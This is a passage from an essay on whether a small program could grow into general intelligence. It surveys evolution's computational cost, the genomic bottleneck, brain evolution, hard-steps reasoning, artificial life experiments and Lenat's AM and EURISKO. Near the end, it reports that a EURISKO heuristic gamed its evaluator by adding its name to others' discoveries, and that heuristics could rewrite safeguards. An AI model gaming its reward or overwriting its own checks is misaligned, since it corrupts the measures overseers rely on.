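The seed of biological evolution was the first thing that could copy itself and pass on some of its copying errors. Nobody knows how complicated it was or how likely it was to form. The seed also includes the evaluator, which was survival on the early Earth. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that evolution already had a physically realistic world, whereas a programmer who wanted to repeat the process would have to simulate one. The tests also became harder without anyone redesigning them, because organisms became one another's predators, prey and competitors.

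Evolution gained new information through births and deaths. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes evolution as a learning process that works over generations, with the number of offspring as its reward. One animal's success or failure reveals very little about which of its genes were good, so evolution needed an enormous number of lives.

Eric Baum has very roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have existed. But the number of possible genomes as long as a human's has nearly 1.9 billion digits, so evolution can't have found ours by random search.

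Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, which is a generous figure, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. A very simple simulation of a neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would therefore take 10³⁷ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom's full range, which allows for cruder and finer simulations, is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. Even at the bottom of that range, the year's total is more than ten trillion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

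People selecting for intelligence could probably manage with far less computation than evolution used. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that are always lethal keep occurring. But Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether avoiding this waste would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 25 would reduce 10³⁷ to a computation that a single laptop could do, but with a saving of only 5, no existing computer could finish within a year.

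Most lineages never became very intelligent. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. Evolution selects for reproductive success rather than intelligence, so a lineage can stop getting smarter while it continues to adapt in other ways. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because a designer could choose an evaluator that rewards ability directly.

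### Sex, mutation rates and evolvability

Yudkowsky classed human evolution as weak self-improvement. He argued that each adaptation for intelligence and language opened up new possibilities and tended to strengthen selection for more, which would let evolution speed up without the process itself improving. He allowed that the "evolution of evolvability" improves this picture somewhat. Selection is only half of the improver, and the other half, which produces the variations, depends on genes that can themselves evolve.

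Sex can combine useful mutations that arise in different members of a population. In an asexual population, the descendants of those members compete, and one of the mutations is often lost. The physicist David MacKay compared the two cases in a simple model where every gene contributes to fitness independently. Selection could add about one bit of information to the genome per generation without sex, and up to roughly the square root of the number of bits that affect fitness with it. If a hundred million bits matter, that limit is 10,000 bits per generation. Real genes affect one another, so the advantage outside the model may be much smaller.

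Mutation rates evolve too. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started an experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Six of them eventually developed faults in DNA repair and began to mutate about a hundred times as often. The faults spread because some bacteria carrying them also acquired useful mutations. In at least one population, later mutations partly lowered the rate again, apparently because the harm from new mutations had come to outweigh the benefit.

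The effects of a mutation also depend on how genes control development. Shulman and Bostrom mention PAX6, a gene that helps direct the growth of eyes in very different animals. In 1995, Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on the fruit fly's version of this gene in tissue that would normally become legs and wings, and eyes grew there. When one gene can trigger the growth of an entire organ, the organ can appear in a new place or in extra copies without having to evolve again.

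By Yudkowsky's definition, these are cases of strong self-improvement, because changes in the genes made evolution better at changing genes. But they do not look like runaway improvement. Sex probably gave evolution a large boost more than a billion years ago, and nothing comparable has improved it since. Such improvements are also hard for evolution to produce, because a gene that would help its carriers' descendants evolve in a million years can spread only if it is useful now or happens to be inherited along with another gene that is. Evolution therefore reached general intelligence through a process that itself improved only a few times, which suggests that a small seed might not need to improve its own learning machinery very much.

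### The genome argument

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so holds 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, the connections between neurons. Zador calculates how much information is needed to list them all. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, without recording their strengths. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the entire genome, which also has to specify how to build the rest of the body.

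The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has ample room to list every connection in its nervous system, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in much the same way in every worm of an inbred strain. A mammal's genome is too small to list every connection in its brain, so it can only contain rules for growing one. The remaining detail has to come from experience or chance.

Describing a randomly wired network takes as many bits as describing a trained one, so the figure of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits can include wiring due to chance and does not measure what a brain knows. The argument does limit the genetic instructions to 775 megabytes, but that is still about 260,000 pages of text at 3,000 characters each. The part that describes how to learn may be much shorter, but these figures aren't enough to calculate its length.

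Zador calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the *genomic bottleneck*, and uses it to argue that animals are not blank slates with a clever learning algorithm. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and colts can walk within hours of birth. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of a different species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador thinks inherited wiring explains how animals learn so quickly, whereas Byrnes expects the explanation to be an undiscovered learning algorithm. Zador describes evolution as an outer learning loop that builds a great deal into an animal before its own learning, the inner loop, begins.

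If Zador is right, the genome is more like a small trained model than an untrained learner. It is still a short seed compared with an adult brain, but natural selection on earlier animals shaped much of its content. A programmer who copied only the brain's learning rule might get a program that learned much more slowly than a child.

### Networks with a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short description can produce a neural network that works from "birth". For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the method works as follows:

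1. Every artificial neuron gets a label of 10 bits.
2. A small "genomic" network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every connected pair fills in the whole of the large network.
3. The large network trains briefly on the digits. The genomic network then learns to reproduce the improved connections, and its output becomes the starting point for the next round.

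After 500 rounds, a genome of 1,973 numbers could specify a network of 636,010 numbers. Without further training, that network recognised 94% of digits, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. A genome of 613 numbers gave 79%. On a harder set of colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

The genome made the network better at the start but no faster at learning. A genome trained on digits even slightly slowed the network when it learned to recognise clothes. But a genome trained on photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the network's original connections did. The experiments show that short descriptions of skilled networks exist, and that some of what they contain is useful for other tasks.

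They show much less about how evolution could find such descriptions. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent and wrote what the large one had learned back into the genome, which animals can't do. Other experiments come closer to biology. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), Stöckl, Lang and Maass used an evolutionary search to adjust how likely different cell types were to connect, and obtained networks with innate control of movement. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports an 8.4-fold advantage in competence for networks grown from a compact artificial genome over randomly wired ones. The comparison included only 65 competent random networks, and their connection strengths followed a different distribution, which may account for some of the difference.

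All these networks are specialists, however, while the conjecture needs a short description of something that can learn almost anything.

### The cell that reads the genome

A genome cannot build an organism by itself. A fertilised egg already contains membranes, a supply of energy and the machinery that turns genes into proteins, and a human embryo also needs a womb. The cell is rather like the programming language in which the genome is written. The seed therefore includes the cell and the womb as well as the genome.

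Instructions that are brief for a cell might be much longer in Python, since a programmer would have to write out what the cell already does. The usual reply is that human cells share most of their basic machinery with those of mice, and much of it with yeast, so the machinery contains little information about human brains. The genome also encodes most of the cell's parts. This reply is sound but incomplete, because billions of years of evolution have also shaped how genes build bodies. Baum argues that the organisation of the genome is itself a valuable representation for an evolutionary search.

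Engineers also don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, because computers run on electricity. Finding that chemistry may have taken up a large part of evolution's search. If the important ideas are all in nervous systems, the relevant search took less than a billion years, which is still a very long time to find a short description.

### One algorithm or many

If the whole cortex uses a single learning algorithm, the genome has to describe it only once. Zador notes that the visual and auditory areas have quite similar wiring, and that neuroscientists have long speculated that the cortex consists of many copies of one "canonical" circuit.

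The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this idea by redirecting nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets towards the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use them to see. The cells formed a less orderly map than those in a normal visual cortex do, so the two areas were not fully interchangeable.

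Yudkowsky argued against a single algorithm by pointing out that each half of the human cortex has 52 areas with visibly different cell structure. One area specialises in faces, and people who lose it have permanent difficulty recognising them. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see any. Zador thinks that inherited circuits provide a scaffold in such cases, and that the animal learns particular faces through experience.

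The evidence fits a common circuit that the genome adjusts for each area. Those adjustments might take a few kilobytes or many megabytes to describe, and nobody has measured how much. The common circuit could also be complicated, even though it is repeated millions of times.

### How human brains differ from those of apes

Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about six million years ago, which is recent for evolution. If the human brain is mostly a larger version of an ape's, making a good learner bigger can bring an enormous gain in ability.

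The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel compares species' brains by dissolving the tissue and counting the cell nuclei. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain is "not extraordinary" in its proportions, which are those expected of a primate brain with as many neurons. But the number of neurons, about 86 billion, is remarkable. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts it at roughly three times the number in gorillas and orangutans, and adds that primate brains pack neurons unusually tightly.

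The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, though. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. That leaves about 6 billion for everything else, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion. Humans therefore have more cortical neurons than elephants, but they may not have more than every other animal. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex.

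Researchers also disagree about whether all parts of the human brain grew in step. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. The share rises with brain size across these primates, so the human figure might be typical for a primate brain of that size. *A Brain for Speech* calls the question contentious and concludes that the prefrontal cortex grows together with other higher areas. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size mainly to fast foetal growth that continues into infancy, caused by changes to a few regulatory genes.

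Scale therefore explains much of the physical difference, but it is less clear how much of the mental difference it explains. In 2002 Yudkowsky estimated that the prefrontal cortex had grown about sixfold over five million years, relative to what a primate of human size would normally have. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows by that factor in less than four years. A program with the right algorithm might then cross the gap between ape and human just by running on newer hardware. But evolution had already been improving the apes' brains for hundreds of millions of years, so we can learn little from them about how a much simpler learner would scale.

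### Culture as the source of human ability

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success mostly to culture. He argues that people copy one another well enough for useful knowledge to build up over generations, until it exceeds what any individual could invent. He cites a comparison by Esther Herrmann and colleagues in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from a demonstration.

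Henrich describes a small Inuit population in northern Greenland that lost many of its older members to an epidemic in the 1820s. Those who survived no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, and went without them for decades until another group of Inuit arrived and taught them. The survivors had normal human brains and urgently needed the tools, but did not reinvent them.

These cases support Chollet's view that a brain achieves little without a culture. Like his argument, they count mainly against a seed that can't learn from people or books.

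Culture can't be the whole explanation either. Chimpanzees that grew up in human homes did not learn to talk, so the brain must be able to make use of the culture around it. In Henrich's account, culture and genes improved each other. Cooking and tools made food easier to digest, which left more energy for the brain, and people who were better at learning from others had more surviving children. Their descendants could then support a richer culture.

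The feedback loop between culture and brain evolution may be the closest thing in nature to strong self-improvement on a large scale, since culture improved the brains that produced it. Yudkowsky judged culture to be weak self-improvement, but he was considering modern humans, whose brains have had little time to change. Over the previous two million years, the loop may have been much stronger. It still depended on natural selection, so each round took generations. Human brains are no larger today than they were 100,000 years ago, perhaps because energy needs and the difficulty of giving birth stopped their growth, but culture's growth has continued to accelerate.

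### Whether evolution was lucky

The evolution of intelligence on Earth may provide almost no evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce, because people could only find themselves on a planet where it had evolved. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In the first, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, a smooth path of small improvements leads to them, and most planets with life produce something like humans. In the second, workable algorithms are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does so. The inhabitants of a successful planet would see that evolution had worked in either case.

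The strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Every evolved civilisation finds that it evolved, so that fact alone favours neither possibility. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely at first, the easy one would become 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would overwhelm almost any contrary evidence, which many people find hard to accept.

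Under the self-sampling assumption alone, other species can provide evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because human observers would exist whether or not octopuses were intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants on separate branches. Evolving these abilities from a simple nervous system was therefore probably not extraordinarily difficult. But the common ancestor may have had a rare, crucial feature that all its descendants inherited, and none of these animals reached human-level intelligence.

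Suppose intelligence requires several *hard steps* in a fixed order, each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. The time evolution took to complete such a step wouldn't reveal how hard it was. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with an example from Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick several locks and only those who succeed report their times. Even if one lock would take a million years on average, the people who succeed will have opened it within the hour, often in 15 minutes or so.

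The timing of humans' appearance gives some evidence about the number of hard steps. Among planets that complete *n* hard steps in time, the proportion that finish within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is *f*ⁿ. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, so with seven hard steps only 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With 20 steps, the figure is about 1%. Under this model, it is also very unlikely that more than one hard step has happened since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that Earth may stay habitable for longer than earlier estimates allowed, which implies fewer hard steps. It adds that even a single hard step could be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

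In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there may have been no hard steps. Complex life may instead have evolved fairly predictably once the environment changed, for example once the air held more oxygen. They do not claim to have disproved the older model. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) defends a version with two or three hard steps, each followed by a long delay while the planet changed. His best candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the first complex cells.

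If those were the unlikely events, they don't hinder a programmer, who has a working computer and doesn't need to evolve a cell. The objection would be much more serious if the unlikely step was in the design of neurons or early brains. Shulman and Bostrom consider this possible because, on their account, nervous systems evolved only once.

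## Experiments with evolving computer programs

Researchers can run natural selection in a computer, on a much smaller scale than in nature. They fill a block of memory with short programs that copy themselves imperfectly and compete for space and processing time. These artificial life experiments are the most literal tests of the small-seed conjecture so far, because the programs are tiny and nobody designs the outcome. They have shown that self-copying programs and some complexity arise easily, but none has produced a general problem-solver.

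### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described a simulated computer called Tierra. Thomas Ray, a biologist, started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, so each takes 5 bits and the whole ancestor takes 400. The rules were as follows:

- The programs share a memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions, and take turns on the processor.
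- A program can read and run any code in the soup, but can write only in its own space and in the space it reserves for its offspring.
- Once the soup is about 80% full, a "reaper" deletes programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that have made the most errors.
- One bit flips at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that the programs copy. Other random errors occur less often.

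Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. The ancestor finds its parts by searching for short marker patterns. A single flipped bit can turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those. The offspring has no copying routine of its own but can run a neighbour's.

More programs that Ray had not planned then evolved. First came 79-instruction programs that resisted this parasite, then a 51-instruction parasite that could live alongside them. "Hyper-parasites" took over the processor time of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, 61-instruction programs appeared that could reproduce only next to similar neighbours, as did 27-instruction cheats that intercepted the exchange between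 them.

But nearly all of this evolution concerned how programs copied themselves. The smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Other abilities brought no advantage in the soup, so a program that could also do arithmetic would only have reproduced more slowly.

Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, favoured neither large nor small programs. Program lengths stayed in the 80s for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to 400–800 within another million or two. Ray never saw a community settle at much larger or smaller sizes after that. Two communities died out soon after their programs grew to 700–1,400 instructions, probably because the error rate per copied instruction stayed the same as the programs got longer. At Tierra's rate, a program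 of 1,000 instructions makes an average of 0.4 to 1 copying errors per offspring, so roughly a third to two-thirds of its offspring contain at least one.

The improver did change slightly. Some parasites copied so inaccurately that they moved pieces of code between programs, which kept evolution going even without random errors. Ray did not show that this made evolution better at finding improvements.

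The seed was also larger than 400 bits, because it included Tierra's language and operating system. Ray had designed the language to tolerate mutation, since almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code.

### Avida and the rewards for simpler steps

Avida, a later system, can reward programs for calculating. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to test whether evolution could produce EQU, a logic function that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction in the language is NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

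Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor. Efficient copying required 15 instructions, and the other 35 were blanks. A program that performed a logic function ran faster and so reproduced sooner. The simplest two functions doubled its speed, six others multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The populations evolved for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

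EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, it appeared after 111 genetic changes, in a program of 60 instructions. EQU depended on 35 of those instructions, since replacing any one of them with a blank destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions.

The change just before EQU appeared had cut the program's fitness by more than half, but EQU did not work without it. In two other populations, EQU also depended on a change that was harmful when it first occurred. An improver that accepted only immediate gains would have rejected all three changes, but a population can keep a worse program alive long enough for the next mutation to occur.

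When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, so no particular step was essential. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these tried more programs on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million).

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good defense of Darwin's theory, but it means that a small seed needs someone or something to provide the steps. Without the short list of nine rewards, the same program and the same mutations achieved nothing. In the population they studied most closely, the leading line of programs could eventually perform all nine functions, and no new function was left to reward.

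### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that could already copy itself, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random bytes. Its main experiment used 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each and a language with ten instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte or form a loop. All other byte values do nothing.

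In each round, or *epoch*, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs it as one 128-byte program. It then cuts the joined program in half and returns both halves to the soup. The programs can overwrite themselves and each other, and no rule rewards any particular behaviour.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. In another 1,000 runs of only 128 epochs, they took over three times, so replicators were rarely present at the start. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes a close parallel with the work of Nils Barricelli, who in the 1950s saw self-copying patterns arise among numbers that followed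 simple local rules.

A follow-up that shares two authors with the 2024 paper reached a different conclusion. The original experiments could detect a replicator only after it had taken over, but Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that detects one as soon as it appears. With interacting programs, they checked about 5 million programs on average before finding the first replicator, compared with 29 million for purely random strings. When they chose random bytes so that half were working instructions, they had to check only 450,000.

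Knierim and colleagues therefore don't consider the interactions an especially powerful search method, though replicators need them to spread. Their faster method used human knowledge about which bytes were likely to be useful, but even without that knowledge, one random string in 29 million copied itself.

Whether replicators emerge from random code depends heavily on the programming language. The 2024 paper also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump elsewhere in the program. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version. Neither language produced any replicators from random code, even after billions of executions. Any particular string of 25 bytes would turn up about once in 10⁶⁰ random tries, although other strings might also work as replicators.

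Replication is easy when the language already has a copy instruction. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such systems with von Neumann-style self-reproducing machines, where the basic rules are simpler and the replicator contains its own constructor.

### Replicators that solve problems

The ability to copy itself does not make a program good at anything else. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copying and calculation could evolve together from random code. The experiment used 524,288 programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor with no instruction for multiplication. The programs were divided into 32 separate groups, or *niches*, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A program that gave correct answers for three inputs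 was up to about three times as likely to interact with another, but it still had to do its own copying.

Over a million epochs, programs evolved that could copy themselves and calculate. The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. A shorter kind that used a Z80 instruction to copy a whole block of memory then took over. It survived mutations better and left room for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

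This is strong self-improvement on a small scale, because a change in the programs made copying more reliable and let them evolve further. But the engineers who designed the Z80 had provided the crucial instruction. When Cicala and colleagues removed it and two similar ones, a slower replicator evolved that copied one byte at a time in a loop. In a separate comparison, they had the system copy the programs exactly, instead of relying on the programs to copy themselves. Those populations solved more of the harder tasks, so an improver that had to evolve was less effective than one the researchers supplied.

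Solutions to harder tasks depended on contact between niches. In the standard setting, 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, so code from an easy task could reach a niche with a harder one. Without this contact, programs solved nothing beyond first-degree polynomials, such as 3*x* + 2. When the entire population worked on one task at a time, each task had 32 times as many programs, but they solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help.

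The paper acknowledges a limit on what the programs could calculate, partly because 32 bytes leave little room. With 64 niches, the most complicated polynomials they could calculate were of the sixth degree.

### Open-ended evolution and its measures

Evolution is *open-ended* if it keeps producing new and useful forms without a built-in limit. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that researchers still don't fully agree on a definition. This makes it hard to tell whether an experiment has succeeded.

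A widely used test, which Mark Bedau and colleagues published in 1998, tracks how long each trait survives, on the theory that useful traits last. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) lists its three main statistics:

- *Diversity* is the number of traits present at a given time.
- *New activity* is the rate at which new adaptive traits appear and persist.
- *Mean cumulative activity* is the number of traits seen so far divided by the number present now.

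The test counts a system as unbounded only if it always shows new activity, which no finite experiment can establish. It also does not distinguish traits that build on earlier ones from traits that replace them. The newer MODES toolbox measures change, novelty, complexity and ecological variety, but some of its metrics make sense only in Avida.

*Computational Life* introduced a measure called *high-order entropy*, which is the unpredictability of the individual bytes in the soup minus the average compressed size per byte. Random noise scores close to zero because it can't be compressed. A soup that contains thousands of copies of one random string scores highly, even if the string does nothing. The measure is therefore good for detecting a takeover by replicators but is a poor guide to whether they are becoming more capable.

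A definition of open-ended evolution in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) requires that every state eventually have a more complex successor, without large drops in complexity. But if complexity means the length of a program's shortest description, a program that stores more and more coin flips also becomes more complex, so the definition needs a measure that excludes noise.

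### Chaitin's model and its oracle

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin avoided this problem by choosing a goal with no upper limit. In *Proving Darwin* (2012), he described a single evolving program whose fitness is the number it prints. A mutation is a randomly chosen program that rewrites the current one, and shorter mutations are more likely to be chosen. If the new program prints a larger number, it replaces the old one.

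Let BB(*N*) be the largest number that any program of up to *N* bits can print before it stops. These *busy beaver* numbers eventually grow faster than any function a computer could calculate, so reaching them takes unlimited mathematical ingenuity. Chaitin proved that his evolving program reaches BB(*N*) after a number of mutations that grows roughly like *N*² to *N*³. Random guessing from scratch would need about 2ᴺ tries. For *N* = 1,000, evolution would need roughly a million to a billion mutations, while the number of random guesses would have more than 300 digits.

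The difficulty is that many mutated programs never stop, and because of the halting problem, no computer can reliably identify them. Chaitin gave his model an *oracle*, an imaginary device that always knows. The proof relies on mutations that work as follows:

1. Give every program of *k* bits a weight of 1/2ᵏ, as in Solomonoff induction. The total weight of all programs that eventually stop is a number between 0 and 1, which Chaitin named Ω (omega).
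2. The evolving program contains an estimate of Ω that is slightly too low. It runs all possible programs side by side until those that have stopped weigh at least as much as the estimate, then prints a number larger than any of theirs.
3. A mutation raises the estimate by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or some other power of 1/2.
4. If the new estimate is still below Ω, the program stops and the mutation may survive. If it is above Ω, the program would wait forever, so the oracle rejects it.

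Once the estimate is within 1/2ᴺ of Ω, every program of up to *N* bits that will ever stop has already done so, and the evolving program prints a number larger than BB(*N*).

The oracle supplies all the hard information. No program much shorter than *N* bits can calculate the first *N* binary digits of Ω, but the oracle reveals about one digit each time it accepts or rejects a useful mutation. The mutations don't need to be random. A short program that tried raising the estimate by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on would need to ask the oracle only about *N* questions, and Chaitin used this as the benchmark for an intelligent designer.

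The model shows that mutation and selection can make unlimited progress if the evaluator has unlimited knowledge. A real experiment could replace the oracle with a time limit, but the numbers would then stop growing at the largest one a program could print in that time.

### Why the experiments level off

*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* observed that Tierra and Avida produce a rich variety of programs at first "yet ultimately peter out". *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) judged that artificial life had not yet matched the open-endedness of biological evolution, and *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most such systems reach a plateau.

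The experiments best support the explanation that programs stop improving because their environments are too poor. In Tierra, programs could succeed only by copying themselves or exploiting other programs, so other complex abilities gave them no advantage. Avida's programs learned logic when the researchers rewarded it, and the Z80 programs solved harder polynomials when easier ones were nearby. In each case, improvement continued about as far as the tasks and the available space allowed. Other organisms can provide new challenges without a designer, as Tierra's parasites did, but so far this competition has produced better ways for programs to copy themselves and exploit others, not general intelligence.

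Too little computation explains the limits of the field as a whole better than it explains some of the individual results. Ray's longest run took about two days on the large computers of his time. One of the 2024 experiments executed about as many instructions every second as that entire run, and it still produced only replicators. The Z80 populations with 32 times as many programs per task also stalled, so more computation does not make up for a missing sequence of tasks. But a complete run of the Z80 experiment used only about 10¹⁵ instructions, and Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate for repeating animal evolution is more than 10²³ times as large. No experiment has come close to testing what a rich environment would produce with that much computation.

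The fixed rules may also contribute to a plateau, but they are not enough to explain one. *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution* (2024) asks how a system could develop new rules without a researcher adding them. The laws of physics are also fixed, as far as anyone knows, yet evolution still produced genes, nervous systems and language, each of which gave later evolution new ways to work. A fixed length of 32 bytes may be enough to explain a plateau, because a program that short has no room for a complicated new mechanism.

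Faulty measures can explain why researchers disagree about which systems are open-ended. But they are unlikely to have hidden a general problem-solver, since anyone could discover one by giving it new problems. The most advanced abilities that programs evolved in these experiments were comparing two strings of bits and calculating a polynomial, and the researchers had rewarded both. Later searches reward programs for learning or have a language model propose the changes, but including a language model makes the seed enormously larger.

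The plateaus are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a self-copying program will become intelligent just by running long enough in a bare computer. They are much weaker evidence against a short program becoming intelligent by learning from a rich world, because none of these programs had such a world.

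## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves

Mutation changes a program blindly. Since the 1970s, researchers have also built programs that choose their own changes, sometimes including changes to the rules they use to choose. The best-known early ones, AM and EURISKO, relied on rules that one person wrote, and both ran out of useful changes. Recent programs use a language model to edit their code. They improve more reliably, but they depend on the enormous amount of human knowledge in the model.

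### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, short for "Automated Mathematician", for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford. It started with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas. One heuristic was to try giving a function the same value for both inputs, which turns addition into doubling. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by how interesting it looked, and worked on the highest-scoring one. It could not prove anything, but it arrived at the counting numbers, multiplication, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

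Then AM slowed down. Lenat thought this was because its heuristics suited sets and lists much better than numbers, and because it could not write new ones. In EURISKO, his next program, he stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, with separate entries for when it applied, what it did and how well it had worked. One heuristic could therefore narrow, broaden or alter another. Each had a numerical "worth" that rose when its suggestions led to something valuable. This was strong self-improvement by design, because the rules that made changes could also change one another.

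EURISKO's most famous success was in a 1981 tournament that Lenat entered, based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of warships under a long rulebook. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets and altered the designs. The resulting fleet, a large number of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a new fleet. But Lenat had gone through the results each morning, throwing out bad ideas and encouraging good ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program about 40%, and thought neither would have won alone.

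EURISKO also produced an early case of a program gaming its evaluator. One of its first new heuristics soon had almost the highest worth possible, and Lenat could not see why. He eventually found that the heuristic did no useful work but added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Heuristics could rewrite any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat put there, so he moved some of the code to a level that they could not change. Another new heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic the program had invented, including itself, and it was one of the first deleted.

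In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown traced much of AM's success to the programming language Lisp. AM's concepts were short Lisp functions, and a small change to one often produces another function that means something in mathematics. For example, a function can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then doing the same for the rest. Removing the comparison of items leaves a function that only checks whether the lists end at the same point, and so whether they have the same length. That test is close to the idea of number. Lisp helped AM much as the Z80's block-copy instruction helped the replicators.

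This advantage faded as AM's ideas moved further from what Lisp can express briefly. It almost disappeared for heuristics, because their Lisp code was long and a small change nearly always ruined them. Lenat made single changes meaningful again by dividing each heuristic into many small entries, but he had to design the entries himself. EURISKO also needed more human knowledge for every new subject, which is why Lenat turned to Cyc.

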